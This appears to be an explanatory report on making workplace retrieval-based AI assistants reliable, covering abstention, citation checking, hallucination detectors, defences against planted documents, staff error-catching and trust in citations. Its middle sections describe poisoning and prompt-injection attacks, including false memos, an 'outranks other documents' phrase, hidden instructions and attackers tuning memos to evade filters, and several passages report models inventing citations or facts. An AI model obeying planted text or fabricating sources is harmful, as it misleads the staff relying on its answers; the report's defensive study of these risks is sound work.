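Telling the assistant to admit when it lacks an answer is easy, but the effect is unreliable, partly because training has rewarded guessing. Retrieval can also make a model more willing to answer. In tests by Joren and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84% of questions without retrieved passages and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 19%. Some of this drop is desirable, since the passages often contained the answer. But the models also gave many wrong answers when the passages lacked enough information to answer the question.

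How well an assistant declines questions it cannot answer depends heavily on the model. In the workplace test by Gupta and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite recognised all 20 unanswerable questions. Llama 3.2 recognised 10% of them without sources, 75% with documents, and 70% when it could also search tasks and chats. Changing the model may therefore help more than rewriting the instructions.

Further training is another option. Joren and colleagues trained open models on examples in which "I don't know" replaced the original answer. The models often gave more right answers afterwards, but still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained. In some versions of the experiment, Mistral 3 abstained more often but answered fewer questions correctly.

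Telling a model to follow retrieved documents strictly can increase errors, as Wu and colleagues' test of GPT-4 suggested. In tests by Ahmed and colleagues, an outdated document overturned 30% of Llama's correct answers and 37% of Qwen's without such an instruction, and 66% and 75% with it. The models followed current documents in 97% to 100% of trials, so the instruction would probably help if an organisation keeps its documents up to date and do harm if it doesn't.

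### Bloomberg's test with real questions

*EvidenT* (Kabra, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant at Bloomberg that searched wikis, policy manuals and product documentation. To prevent errors, Bloomberg relied mainly on instructions in the prompt, which told the assistant to use only the retrieved documents, cite their addresses, and reply "Not sufficient information to answer" when it couldn't answer accurately. Over a month, 55 employees in areas such as support, operations and compliance asked it about 4,000 questions.

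The employees liked the fluent answers but often ran into three problems. Some links were made up but looked like real company addresses, and others showed citation drift. Even when the link was right, the supporting sentence could be hard to find in a long document.

The team's remedy, called EvidenT, has the model copy its evidence before it writes an answer:

1. The existing search engines for the company's various document collections return their best matches.
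2. A language model copies the relevant passages from these documents word for word, along with the address of each source.
3. A program compares each passage with the document at that address.
4. A second call to the language model writes the answer using only the passages that passed, with a link after each sentence. Clicking the link takes the employee to the highlighted passage in the source.

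The comparison in the third step uses no language model. It counts sequences of five consecutive words:

overlap = five-word sequences in the passage that also occur in the source / all five-word sequences in the passage

The program keeps the passage if the overlap is above 0.7. If the overlap is lower but not zero, it keeps only the matching part. If nothing matches, it looks for the passage in the other retrieved documents and corrects the link if it finds it there. Otherwise it discards the passage.

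| Passage copied by the model | Sequences | Found in the source | Overlap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Reception retains entry records for 90 days." | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | Kept |
| "Reception retains entry records for 60 days." (miscopied) | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | Cut to "Reception retains entry records for" |
| "Keep visitor logs for 30 days." (old policy) | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | Kept |

The program removes the model's mistake in the second row. But the outdated rule in the third row gets a perfect score, because the model copied it accurately from a real company document. The employee would get the answer "30 days" with a working link to the sentence it came from, which might make the false answer more convincing.

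Kabra and colleagues compared EvidenT with two kinds of prompt on about 500 questions from the pilot, using two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each question, experts had identified at least one document sufficient to answer it. One kind of prompt, direct prompting, was an instruction to include citations in the answer, and the other required a citation after every sentence.

| Method | Answers with a link to a page that the search had not returned: 8B / 70B | Answers citing an expert-approved source: 8B / 70B |
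|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 31% / 18% | 52% / 73% |
| Citation after every sentence | 54% / 23% | 47% / 71% |
| EvidenT | 0% / 0% | 77% / 93% |

The stricter prompt made invented links more common, perhaps because a model that must cite something after every sentence will sometimes make up an address. EvidenT eliminated them in this test, largely because it discards any passage that it can't find in a retrieved document. With no cases in about 500 answers, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%. The share of answers that cited an approved source rose by 20 to 30 percentage points. (The paper's headline gain of 29% appears to be the relative improvement for the larger model only.)

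Before the matching step, the smaller model attached the wrong address in 24% of cases and the larger one in 13.5%. With the larger model, the filter reduced the share of copied passages that were partly unsupported from 10.7% to 0.6% and kept 91% of passages at least in part. A threshold of 0.9 would have reduced the unsupported share to 0.2% but kept only 81% of the passages, so stricter matching discards evidence that the answer may need.

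The filter can miss a small but important change in a long passage. A 30-word passage has 26 five-word sequences, and one wrong number affects at most five of them. The overlap is still at least 21/26, or 0.81, so the filter keeps the passage. The 0.6% figure would not include this error, because the team used the same overlap score to measure unsupported text. An organisation could also check separately that every number and date in a passage appears in its source.

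None of these results measures whether the answers were true, so the improvement doesn't show that false answers fell from 31% to zero. An answer counts as citing an approved source if at least one of its links is on the experts' list, even if the assistant misread the document or also cited the old policy. The improvement is still useful, because an employee with the right document open can check the answer quickly.

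Bloomberg then used the system for five months with more than 200 employees. The share of answers that users marked as helpful was 28% higher in relative terms than with the earlier assistant, and their ratings of relevance rose by 19%. The paper gives no starting level for the helpful share, so the rise in percentage points is unknown. About 90% of users kept using the assistant. Kabra and colleagues warn against treating these figures as the effect of EvidenT alone, because the search, the screen design and the mix of users also influence them. Employees may also mark false answers as helpful.

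The average response time rose from about 10 seconds to 12, a small increase compared with that of methods that call a model several times to verify each claim. A more important limitation is that the system suits questions whose answer is already written down. It is not designed for heavy paraphrasing or for conclusions that combine several sources, and the researchers tested it only with text and open models.

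### Automatic hallucination detectors

A detector compares the finished answer with the retrieved passages and flags unsupported claims. Unlike EvidenT's word matching, it can assess a paraphrase. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) mentions LettuceDetect, which marks individual unsupported words, and MiniCheck, which checks whether a document supports a claim. The paper's own system adds a second check and then tries to repair the answer. Many developers instead prompt another language model to act as judge.

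*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) compared several detectors on answers written from supplied passages. The judge was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the trained detector was a version of Mistral 7B. Precision is again the share of a detector's flags that were correct, and recall is the share of bad answers it caught.

| Test set | Detector | Precision | Recall |
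|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Language model as judge | 48% | 86% |
| RAGTruth | Trained detector | 64% | 70% |
| RAGTruth | Comparison of repeated answers | 21% | 92% |
| TRIVIA+ | Language model as judge | 60% | 82% |
| TRIVIA+ | Trained detector | 58% | 77% |
| HaluEval | Language model as judge | 78% | 87% |
| HaluEval | Trained detector | 99.9% | 99.3% |

The near-perfect result on HaluEval is misleading, because a model wrote the false answers on request. Those answers differ from ordinary mistakes in ways that a trained detector learns to spot. RAGTruth and TRIVIA+ contain unintended mistakes made by models. A buyer should therefore ask which kind of error a vendor used to test its detector.

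Detectors also did worse with more text to check. On TRIVIA+, the judge's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.71 when the passages had fewer than 1,000 characters and 0.62 when they had more than 5,000. The trained detector's score fell from 0.73 to 0.50. Ten passages of 512 tokens, as in EnterpriseRAG-Bench, come to around 20,000 characters, so a detector in an office assistant would usually have more than 5,000 characters to check.

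Precision depends on how common errors are. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that hallucination rates in RAGTruth's question-answering set ranged from 4.4% of answers for GPT-4 to 51.2% for Llama 2 7B. The judge's results imply that about 18% of the answers it was tested on were bad and that it wrongly flagged about 20% of the sound ones. The table applies the judge's recall and false-alarm rate to an assistant that makes unsupported claims in only 5% of its answers.

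| Per 1,000 answers | 18% bad, as in the test | 5% bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers | 182 | 50 |
| Bad answers flagged | 156 | 43 |
| Bad answers missed | 26 | 7 |
| Sound answers flagged | 168 | 195 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 48% | 18% |

With the better assistant, more than four in five flags are false alarms. If the tool hides every flagged answer, staff lose 195 sound answers to avoid 43 bad ones. If it shows a warning instead, almost a quarter of all answers carry one. The trained detector would flag about 83 sound answers but catch only 35 of the 50 bad ones. For drug doses, an organisation might accept that many false alarms. For everyday questions, it would probably do better to flag only the clearest cases, even though it would miss more errors.

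The true number of false alarms may be lower. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) reports that RAGTruth's human labellers missed many hallucinations, so some of the judge's apparent false alarms were probably correct. But specialised company material may be harder to judge than these public questions. At Bloomberg, a language model's ratings of whether passages were relevant to employees' questions correlated only weakly (0.3) with human reviewers' ratings.

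Chen and colleagues assume that the supplied passages are accurate, so even a perfect detector of this kind would accept an answer of "30 days" taken from the old visitor-log policy.

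## Which measures stop planted documents?

A check that compares an answer with its sources will accept the seven-day limit on visitor logs, because the planted memo supports it. To prevent that answer, an organisation has to keep the memo out of the index, drop it from the search results, limit its influence on the model, or find and delete it afterwards. Researchers have done far more work on the later stages than on the first. The table shows how Xu and colleagues sorted 64 papers on attacks and 56 on defences by the stage at which the attack or defence mainly acts.

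| Stage | Attack papers | Defence papers |
|---|---|---|
| Stored documents, before any search | 42 | 4 |
| Search and ranking | 5 | 12 |
| Retrieved text in the model's context | 1 | 21 |
| Leaks of confidential content | 16 | 19 |

The gap is less alarming than it looks, because a later defence can still stop an attack that began with a stored document. But even in the first row, two of the four papers describe ways to trace a false answer back to its source afterwards, rather than dealing with what enters the index.

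The survey also separates attacks on questions the attacker knows in advance from attacks on a whole range of future questions. Thirty-one of the attack papers cover the broader kind, but only two of the 56 defences address it, and both protect private data. A contractor who slants every answer about a rival would therefore face defences designed for a different problem.

### Control over who can add a document

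An organisation can restrict its assistant to answering questions about rules from a collection of approved policies, where only the security department can publish and a second person has to approve each change. An employee can still save a false memo to the shared drive, but the assistant will not use it to answer these questions, however convincing it is, because the control depends only on where a document is stored.

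Requiring approval delays updates and limits what the assistant can draw on. If approval takes two weeks, the assistant gives the old retention period for two weeks longer. It also can't use anything staff have written only in chats and emails. In Gupta and colleagues' small workplace, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was much less accurate without tasks and chat messages.

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov tested a comparable restriction on the web by blocking the research agent Co-STORM from using eight sites with content from ordinary users. This stops attackers from reaching the agent through those sites. The agent did not search for replacements, and the average number of pages it retrieved per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2. The quality score of its reports fell only slightly, from 4.30 to 4.26 on a five-point scale. The researchers conclude that blocking lowers the quality of the reports, and they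 suspect that the scale mostly measures how well the model writes.

A provenance record (who wrote a document, when, and who changed it) lets the tool treat sources differently, for example by accepting retention periods only from the security department. The software has to create this record itself, since anyone can type "approved policy" at the top of a memo. Even a reliable record shows only where a claim came from, not whether it is true. The attacker in the ConfusedPilot study used her own account to write a memo on a subject within her job, so the memo's provenance record would have shown nothing wrong.

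An organisation can also make planted documents less effective by having more correct ones. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) added correct passages to Natural Questions in two steps. PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62% to 11% and then to 3%. The success rate of CorruptRAG's rewritten version, which presents the true answer as out of date, stayed higher, falling from 88% to 50% and then to 20%. Few companies could copy this safely, because they would have to state the 90-day rule in a dozen places, and any copy they forgot to update when the rule changed would be out of date.

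### Filters that look for odd text

Once a planted document is in the index, a filter on the search results is the next chance to stop it. Many filters detect unusual text. One common type calculates each passage's perplexity, the measure of unpredictability that Souly and colleagues used to detect gibberish, and removes passages above a threshold. This works against passages of meaningless characters but is unlikely to catch a memo that a person or a language model wrote in ordinary sentences.

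A perplexity filter can remove genuine text and keep planted text. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov compared 300 extracts from real web pages with 300 to which they had added advertising for an invented product. The altered extracts were slightly more predictable, because language models write advertisements more smoothly than people write forum posts. A filter that removed unpredictable text would have discarded genuine posts and kept the advertisements. It might also discard genuine office documents full of project codes and abbreviations. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) notes that RAGuard, a filter based partly on perplexity, has limited effect on technical collections.

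Asking a language model to judge each passage is more flexible but takes more computation. For the three web agents, screening every retrieved page would have increased the number of model calls by 33% to 61%. The researchers calculated this increase but did not measure how many planted texts the screening would catch.

Some filters nevertheless have excellent published results. Kumar and Sahaym (2026) argue in *Ranking Is Not Deciding* that many of these results depend on an unintended feature of the test documents. PoisonedRAG's software places the target question, word for word, in front of every planted passage. Few genuine documents open with an employee's exact question, so a filter can catch planted passages by detecting the copied question, without recognising anything false. At least eight of 21 published evaluations of defences used such passages, and five others used planted texts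 with a different giveaway, such as unusual length or a repeated fragment.

Kumar and Sahaym removed such giveaways but left the false claim in place. The table shows the share of planted documents that each filter let through.

| Filter | Change to the planted documents | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGuard | Copied question removed | 19% | 76% |
| First stage of TrustRAG | Filler added to reach normal length | 0% | 83% |
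| Kumar and Sahaym's own filter | Filler added to reach normal length | 0% | 99% |

An attacker would lose little by leaving out the question, since the search still returned 93% of the shortened PoisonedRAG passages. The filler in the other two tests was only shuffled words, which a person would notice immediately.

The test of their own filter also shows how AUROC, a common measure of how well a filter ranks planted documents above genuine ones, can mislead a buyer. Suppose a filter scores planted documents 0.9 and genuine ones 0.1, and blocks everything above 0.5. After a small change to the wording, the planted documents score 0.4. They still rank above all the genuine ones, so the AUROC remains perfect, but the filter no longer blocks any of them. In the actual test, the AUROC was still 0.953 when the filter missed 99% of the planted documents. Lowering the threshold until the filter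 wrongly blocked 5% of genuine documents would have reduced the misses to 32%.

Twelve of the 21 evaluations do not report how many genuine documents the filter removes at its working threshold. Kumar and Sahaym found that RAGuard removed about 10% of genuine documents, TrustRAG's first stage removed 24%, and a filter that looks for contradictions between passages removed 42%. The contradiction filter also took seven seconds per question on an ordinary processor. Removing a genuine document does the most harm when it is the only one with the answer. Their study is a preprint, and they tested their own rebuilt version of RAGuard, so the original might perform somewhat differently.

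### Answering from each passage separately

Another approach is to accept that some planted passages will reach the model and limit what each one can do. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, in which the model answers the question once from each passage and the software combines the answers. A memo with the words "This document trumps other documents" has no effect on the answers from other passages, because the model processes each passage separately.

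For multiple-choice questions, the software counts votes. Suppose that seven of ten passages give 90 days for visitor logs and three give 30. An attacker who changes m passages from 90 to 30 takes m votes from one side and gives them to the other:

margin = (7 − m) − (3 + m) = 4 − 2m

| Passages altered | Votes for 90 days | Votes for 30 days | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
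| 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | −2 |

One altered passage cannot change the result, two can force a tie, and three can reverse it. Adding passages has the same effect in the worst case, where each new passage pushes a genuine one out of the top ten. An attacker who wants "7 days" to win needs four passages, because that answer starts with no votes. An attacker content with "30 days" needs fewer, because the outdated policy already gives that answer some votes.

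Open answers are harder to count because different wordings, such as "90 days" and "three months", can mean nearly the same thing. One version of RobustRAG therefore extracts the keywords from each separate answer, keeps those that appear often enough, and has the model write a final answer from the keywords alone. In the main settings, a keyword had to appear in at least a fifth of the answers or in three, whichever was fewer. With ten answers the threshold is two, so it would take two memos to get "7 days" onto the list. In the example above, both "90 days" and "30 days" would pass. The model might still choose the old rule, because the final prompt lists the keywords alphabetically without their counts.

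This design allows the researchers to prove that some answers will stay correct whatever the planted passage contains. They call the share of questions with such answers the certified accuracy. With ten passages, one of them malicious, it was 69% to 71% for multiple-choice questions, 31% to 38% for open questions about recent news, and 26% to 36% for open questions from the Natural Questions dataset. These figures are the minimum accuracy under such an attack, even if the attacker knows the defence in full. Without an attack, RobustRAG answered 78% to 81% of the multiple-choice questions and 61% to 71% of the news questions correctly.

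Xiang and colleagues also tried two real attacks, PoisonedRAG and injected instructions. The attacks succeeded in 37% to 100% of cases against ordinary retrieval, depending on the task and model, and in at most 15% against RobustRAG. RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long to answer as ordinary retrieval. The tests used only 50 to 100 questions per collection and small models that are now old, but the voting argument does not depend on the model's age.

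Having the model answer from each passage separately works well for questions that one passage can settle. If one passage contains the general rule on visitor logs and another the exception for contractors, none of the answers will include both. The model could read passages in groups of three, which restored some of the lost accuracy in one test, but a planted passage then spoils the answer from its whole group.

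### When the true answer is in one document

RobustRAG's guarantee holds only if useful honest passages outnumber malicious ones. Xiang and colleagues consider this reasonable for web search, where an attacker can rarely take over most of the top results. Certified accuracy fell to zero when five of the ten passages were malicious.

Inside an organisation, a fact often appears in only one document. If the 90-day rule appears in a single policy, one false memo ties the vote and a second wins it. Zhang, Xin and colleagues found that searches returned only one correct passage for most questions in Natural Questions, even though that dataset draws on all of Wikipedia. Lu and colleagues built ToxicRAG for an attacker who plants one document per question, but did not test it against any defence.

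Voting also gives the wrong result when most of the documents contain the same honest mistake. With four copies of the old policy and one of the new, RobustRAG would protect the false answer "30 days" from interference. RobustRAG ignores dates because an attacker may forge them.

The software could give each author one vote instead of counting passages, so that an employee could not outvote an honest colleague by saving ten false memos. The vote would then be tied, one author against the other. To break the tie, the software would need a record that the security department decides how long reception keeps visitor logs, so this measure still depends on provenance.

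### Thirteen attacks against seven defences

Zhang, Xin and colleagues compared defences under the same conditions, with GPT-4o-mini as the answering model and five retrieved passages per question. The table shows attack success rates on Natural Questions for four of their 13 attacks. In the last column, the attacker was trying to make the assistant refuse to answer.

| Defence | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG, rewritten | Instruction to give a false answer | Instruction to refuse |
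|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 88% | 94% | 85% |
| Rewording the question | 62% | 83% | 93% | 88% |
| Perplexity filter | 60% | 89% | 94% | 85% |
| Filter on the length of the embedding | 61% | 89% | 94% | 85% |
| InstructRAG | 57% | 62% | 41% | 7% |
| AstuteRAG | 58% | 69% | 42% | 8% |
| RobustRAG | 31% | 26% | 28% | 53% |
| TrustRAG | 5% | 4% | 3% | 1% |

The two filters made almost no difference. InstructRAG tells the model to examine the passages critically, and AstuteRAG has it reconcile them with its own knowledge. Both methods worked well against instructions to refuse but poorly against false facts.

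TrustRAG did best by a wide margin. It removes passages that are suspiciously alike, then checks the rest against what the model learned in training. The second step probably explains much of its success. The retrieval F1 score for PoisonedRAG was 0.96. Since recall cannot exceed 1, precision must have been at least 0.96 / (2 − 0.96), or 0.92, so at least 92% of the passages the search returned were false. Yet 68% of the answers with TrustRAG were right, and most of those must have come from the model's training. That training doesn't cover a company's visitor logs or internal rules, so an organisation has little reason to expect a similar result for questions about them.

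The same calculation explains why RobustRAG did worse here, where honest passages were a small minority, than in its creators' tests. TrustRAG also seems to make answers less accurate when there is no effective attack to stop. One attack, Phantom, failed completely without a defence, and 99% of the answers were right, compared with 82% when TrustRAG was used.

Zhang, Xin and colleagues also tested different answering models and found that Claude resisted planted passages much better than the others, but all ten were still vulnerable. Some designs avoid planted text by skipping the search when the model can answer without it, which doesn't help with questions about internal facts.

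### What counts as a successful defence

A lower attack success rate can hide new errors. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) recorded each answer with and without planted passages, and with and without a defence. With one planted passage per question, the TrustRAG defence removed the attacker's answer from 20 of 100 replies to HotpotQA questions but introduced it into 20 others, so 60 replies contained it both with and without the defence.

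Those counts came from a program that searched the replies for the attacker's answer. When the researchers read the 40 replies, they confirmed 16 of the 20 improvements but only 6 of the 20 new failures. In the other 14 reported failures, the model mentioned the false answer while questioning or rejecting it. When a language model scored the replies by whether they agreed with the false answer, TrustRAG cut the attacker's successes from 35 to 11. Without the defence, however, staff would not have received the false answers in the six confirmed failures.

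Dahal and Xiong found that adding a simple warning to be cautious about unreliable evidence increased agreement with the false answer, from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on Natural Questions. This conflicts with the modest gains from InstructRAG's longer instructions, so an organisation should test such a warning with its own model before using it.

In tests, a detector that looks for unusual patterns in the search scores caught 59 of 60 successful attacks when one of the five passages was false, but none when all five were. A false passage can stand out among four genuine ones, but not among four similar false ones. RobustRAG also fails when all five passages are false, so installing both would give less protection than it seems to.

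### Attackers who know the defence

Most of these tests use attacks that already existed when the defence was built. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and writes a document to get past it. Xu and colleagues found that researchers had tested few defences against such attackers. RobustRAG and RAGShield are two exceptions. RAGShield compares numerical claims across sources and over time, so it could in principle detect that the figure for visitor logs had changed from 90 days to seven.

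*Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), another survey, gives a more favourable count. It covers 47 works on defences against poisoning, injected instructions and provenance failures, and raises few concerns about adaptive testing in 51% of them. The two surveys classify papers differently, so both descriptions may be fair. According to the later survey, defences that appear to work routinely fail against adaptive attackers, and one attack that used knowledge of the search model made document detectors miss up to about 96% of planted texts. Kumar and Sahaym attacked their own filter with full knowledge of how it worked, and 97.7% of the planted documents got through, so they do not claim that the filter protects anyone.

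Defences can also fail against attackers who know nothing about them. In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) planted a single document of at most 100 words that names the correct answer, denies it and explains why a false one should replace it. They tested this attack against rewording, InstructRAG, AstuteRAG, RobustRAG and TrustRAG. Each defence lowered the success rate but still let some attacks through in some settings.

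An employee is well placed to adapt, because they can ask the assistant about visitor logs, see whether the memo works, and edit it until it does.

### Instructions hidden in documents

When a planted document contains an instruction as well as a false fact, the organisation has three further options. The first is to mark retrieved text as untrusted, for instance by placing it between special markers and telling the model not to follow any instructions between them. The model is then less likely to obey a planted instruction, but it still might. Zhang, Xin and colleagues tested a related kind of prompting, InstructRAG, which has the model read the passages critically. It more than halved the success rate of injected instructions, but 41% still succeeded.

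A classifier can look for instructions in each document before the model reads it. Attackers can disguise these instructions by addressing them to a person, as in the EchoLeak email. A strict classifier would also block genuine policies that contain sentences such as "This policy replaces all earlier versions".

Limiting what the assistant can do after it reads a bad instruction is more dependable. An assistant that can't load outside images, send mail or change files has fewer ways to leak data or cause damage, however the attacker words the request. But a search assistant's main action is writing answers, which the organisation can't take away. These limits would have blocked the last step of EchoLeak, but they wouldn't prevent the "7 days" answer.

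### Tracing a false answer and removing its source

When somebody reports a false answer, the organisation needs to find the document behind it. The links under the answer can help, but an injected instruction can suppress them, so the tool should keep its own log of each question, the passages that reached the model, and their authors and versions at the time. Without the versions, an attacker can hide the manipulation by changing "7 days" back to "90 days" before anyone looks.

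The log shows which passages the model read, but not which one caused the answer. Dahal and Xiong tested this by removing planted passages and generating the answer again, and an investigator can do the same with each suspect passage. If the context contained two false memos and the genuine policy, removing either memo alone may leave the answer at "7 days", and the investigator would wrongly conclude that neither memo caused it. The investigator also has to remove both memos together, or give the model one passage at a time.

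Two papers in the survey by Xu and colleagues describe methods that automate this work. RAGForensics looks for the passages responsible for a bad output, and RAGOrigin, the method in *Who Taught the Lie?*, scores each passage using signals from the search and the response. The published tests may overstate how well such tools work. Kumar and Sahaym examined the RAGOrigin data and found the target question in all 500 planted texts and in none of 9,500 genuine ones, so a plain text search for the question would have found every planted text with no false alarms.

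After deleting the memo, the organisation has to look for copies of its claim in later plans, summaries and saved answers. It can use the log of staff questions to find other employees who asked about visitor logs while the memo was in the index, and correct what they were told. Keeping this log is also a risk, because the questions may reveal confidential matters.

### What official advice adds

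The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's advice on access limits, logs, monitoring and the origin of data also applies to planted documents, but laboratory evidence supports some parts better than others. Restricting sources makes sense in principle and has been tested indirectly, on web agents. Logs provide the records needed for tracing, although the tests of tracing tools have been easy. Monitoring has the weakest support when it means looking for odd documents, because a competent forger will make a planted document look ordinary.

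## Do staff notice wrong answers?

Some false answers will get past any filter or detector, so many organisations also tell staff to check what the assistant writes. How much this helps depends on the catch rate, the share of wrong answers that staff notice before using them. In an invented example, staff receive 1,000 answers in a month, and 5% of them are wrong. If staff catch 40% of the errors, 30 pass:

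errors that pass = answers × error rate × (1 − catch rate) = 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.60 = 30

| Catch rate | Errors caught | Errors that pass | Share of remaining answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 50 | 5.0% |
| 20% | 10 | 40 | 4.0% |
| 40% | 20 | 30 | 3.1% |
| 60% | 30 | 20 | 2.1% |
| 80% | 40 | 10 | 1.0% |
| 90% | 45 | 5 | 0.5% |

If staff catch 40% of an assistant's errors, they may be checking every answer badly or checking half of them well. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong. If staff check 500 answers and find 80% of the 25 errors in them, they catch 20. At three minutes per check, this takes 25 hours, or 75 minutes for each error found. If the assistant made half as many errors and staff still caught 40% of them, 15 would remain, the same number as if staff caught 70% of the original 50.

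How staff check answers also limits how many errors they catch. Comparing an answer with its source won't expose an error that comes from an outdated file unless the employee notices that the file is old.

### What staff reported in government trials

For *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot*, the UK's Department for Business and Trade (2025) asked its staff about false answers from Microsoft 365 Copilot. It gave out 1,000 licences from October to December 2024, about 70% to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. In November, it asked the licence holders to keep a one-week diary of every task they used Copilot for, and about a third replied.

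Of 300 respondents, 22% said they had encountered "false or misleading information presented as fact" from Copilot, 43% said they had not and 11% did not know. Another 22% left the question blank, and 3% had not used the tool. Among those who answered yes or no, about one in three had noticed such information.

These figures count people who noticed an error, not errors. Someone who believed a false answer would have said no. The share who notice at least one error depends on three things:

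share who notice = 1 − (1 − error rate × catch rate)^(answers read)

The survey doesn't show whether the assistant is reliable and its users careful, or the assistant is unreliable and its users careless. Suppose each person read 30 answers. If 1% of the answers were wrong and staff caught 82% of the errors, about 22% of staff would notice at least one error. That share would be about the same if 10% of the answers were wrong and staff caught only 8% of the errors.

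The department also asked, for 1,424 recorded tasks, whether checking took more or less time with Copilot than without it. Staff said it took less time for 51% of email-writing tasks and 48% of tasks transcribing or summarising a meeting. They said it took longer for 30% of tasks involving slides and 29% of those involving code, although there were only 17 code reviews. Checking may have taken less time because the text needed less of it, or because staff trusted the text more than they should have. In interviews, some users admitted that they didn't check every output and might be less thorough with outputs they weren't going to share.

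The trial gives limited evidence about search assistants because only 57 of the tasks were searches for existing information and another 124 were simple questions. Much of the remaining work was writing, where the user often knows what the text should contain. Interviewees who used Copilot in limited ways, such as improving the tone of an email they had drafted, tended to report few false statements.

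A small test within the same evaluation suggests that users' impressions of their own work can be wrong. Researchers watched 11 employees do set tasks with or without Copilot, and assessors marked the results without knowing who had used it. In an Excel data task, Copilot users scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy and took 25 minutes, while those without it scored 2.7 and took under 21 minutes. Yet in the diaries, staff had estimated that Copilot saved them more than half an hour on each data analysis task. Copilot users did better at summarising reports, scoring 4 for accuracy against 2.5 and taking less than a third of the time. With two or three people in each group, differences in skill could explain either result.

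Australia ran a larger trial in the first half of 2024. The Decoder's *Australian government pilots Microsoft Copilot with mixed results* reports that the trial covered 56 agencies and drew feedback from more than 2,000 participants, though only hundreds answered some questions. The trial had 5,765 licences, and two-thirds of participants used Copilot a few times a week or less, according to iTnews' *Gov Copilot trial unsettled by usage metrics and unmet expectations*. Occasional users have few chances to encounter a false answer, let alone notice one. The government's Digital Transformation Agency and the consultancy Nous Group, which evaluated the trial, asked participants how they thought Copilot affected efficiency and quality, so their evaluation has the same weakness as the British diaries.

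The UK Government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* describes a cross-government experiment with 20,000 licences in 12 organisations, including the Department for Business and Trade. The department warns against comparing its findings with those of other departments, because their methods and aims differed. To measure directly how often staff notice wrong answers, an organisation would have to give reviewers answers with known errors and count how many of the errors they find.

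### Citations raise trust even when they are wrong

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025, Massachusetts Institute of Technology) is one of the largest experiments on what makes people believe an answer. Its 4,927 participants, representative of US adults, read answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. The answers came from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Li and Aral kept the text of each answer the same and randomly varied what surrounded it. Participants then rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was.

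| Addition to the answer | Effect on trust |
|---|---|
| Valid references | Higher than with no references |
| Invented, broken or invalid references | Higher, by about as much as with valid ones |
| Colours showing the AI's confidence | Lower than with no colours |
| A note that few users found the answer helpful | Lower than with a note that most did |
| An explanation of how AI search works | No effect on average |

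Participants trusted the text more when it had references, although the text was otherwise identical. They also clicked more and spent longer on the results, so some evidently used the references. That didn't make false references less persuasive overall. The effect varied by subject and was statistically significant for only three of the nine questions: inflation policy, civilian oversight of the police, and whether AI will replace jobs.

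Confidence marks may make readers more cautious without helping them choose which statements to doubt. In one experiment, one version coloured only low-confidence text, in orange, and another also coloured high-confidence text green. Trust fell in both, but by less when some text was green. According to the abstract, the marks reduce trust whether confidence is high or low, but no participant saw green alone, so the experiment doesn't show what a high-confidence mark does by itself.

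On average, participants trusted the same text less when it appeared as an AI answer than when it appeared as ordinary search results. But participants who often used AI trusted its answers more, as did those with degrees and those who had worked in technology. People may well learn from experience how useful the tool is before they learn where it fails. Participants who trusted the answers more also spent less time evaluating them.

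In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect of references. They showed people a commercial chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations, some of them random. Participants trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones. Those who checked the citations reported lower trust. Checking may have exposed bad citations, but participants chose whether to check, and those who already doubted the answer may have been more likely to do so.

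Both experiments measured what people said they trusted, not whether they acted on a false answer. Li and Aral's participants also had no professional responsibility for the result. An employee who knows the company's rules might be harder to persuade, and one in a hurry might be easier. Still, the results are a reason not to rely on links to alert staff to false answers, because a link lets staff check an answer but also makes it more convincing if they don't.

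### The football match that never took place

In autumn 2025, West Midlands Police advised Birmingham's safety advisory group, which considers safety at sports grounds, on a match between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. On 16 October, the group decided that visiting fans should get no tickets. After strong public criticism, its chair asked the police to submit a written report on the information behind their assessment to a further meeting on 24 October.

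The report stated that Maccabi Tel Aviv's most recent match in Britain had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but there was no such match. The chief inspector of constabulary investigated the report in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026). One interviewee from the force told his inspectors that the claim came from a Microsoft Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination".

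The chief constable, Craig Guildford, had told the inspectors that the force did not use AI for the report. On 6 January 2026, he told a parliamentary committee, "We do not use AI." According to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*, he said that an officer had found nothing in football intelligence systems and had "basically Googled" earlier matches. Days later, he wrote to the committee that he had only recently learned that the match came from Copilot. It is unclear whether Copilot had searched the web, the force's own files or nothing at all. If the intelligence systems really held nothing relevant, this was the kind of question on which a language model is most likely to guess.

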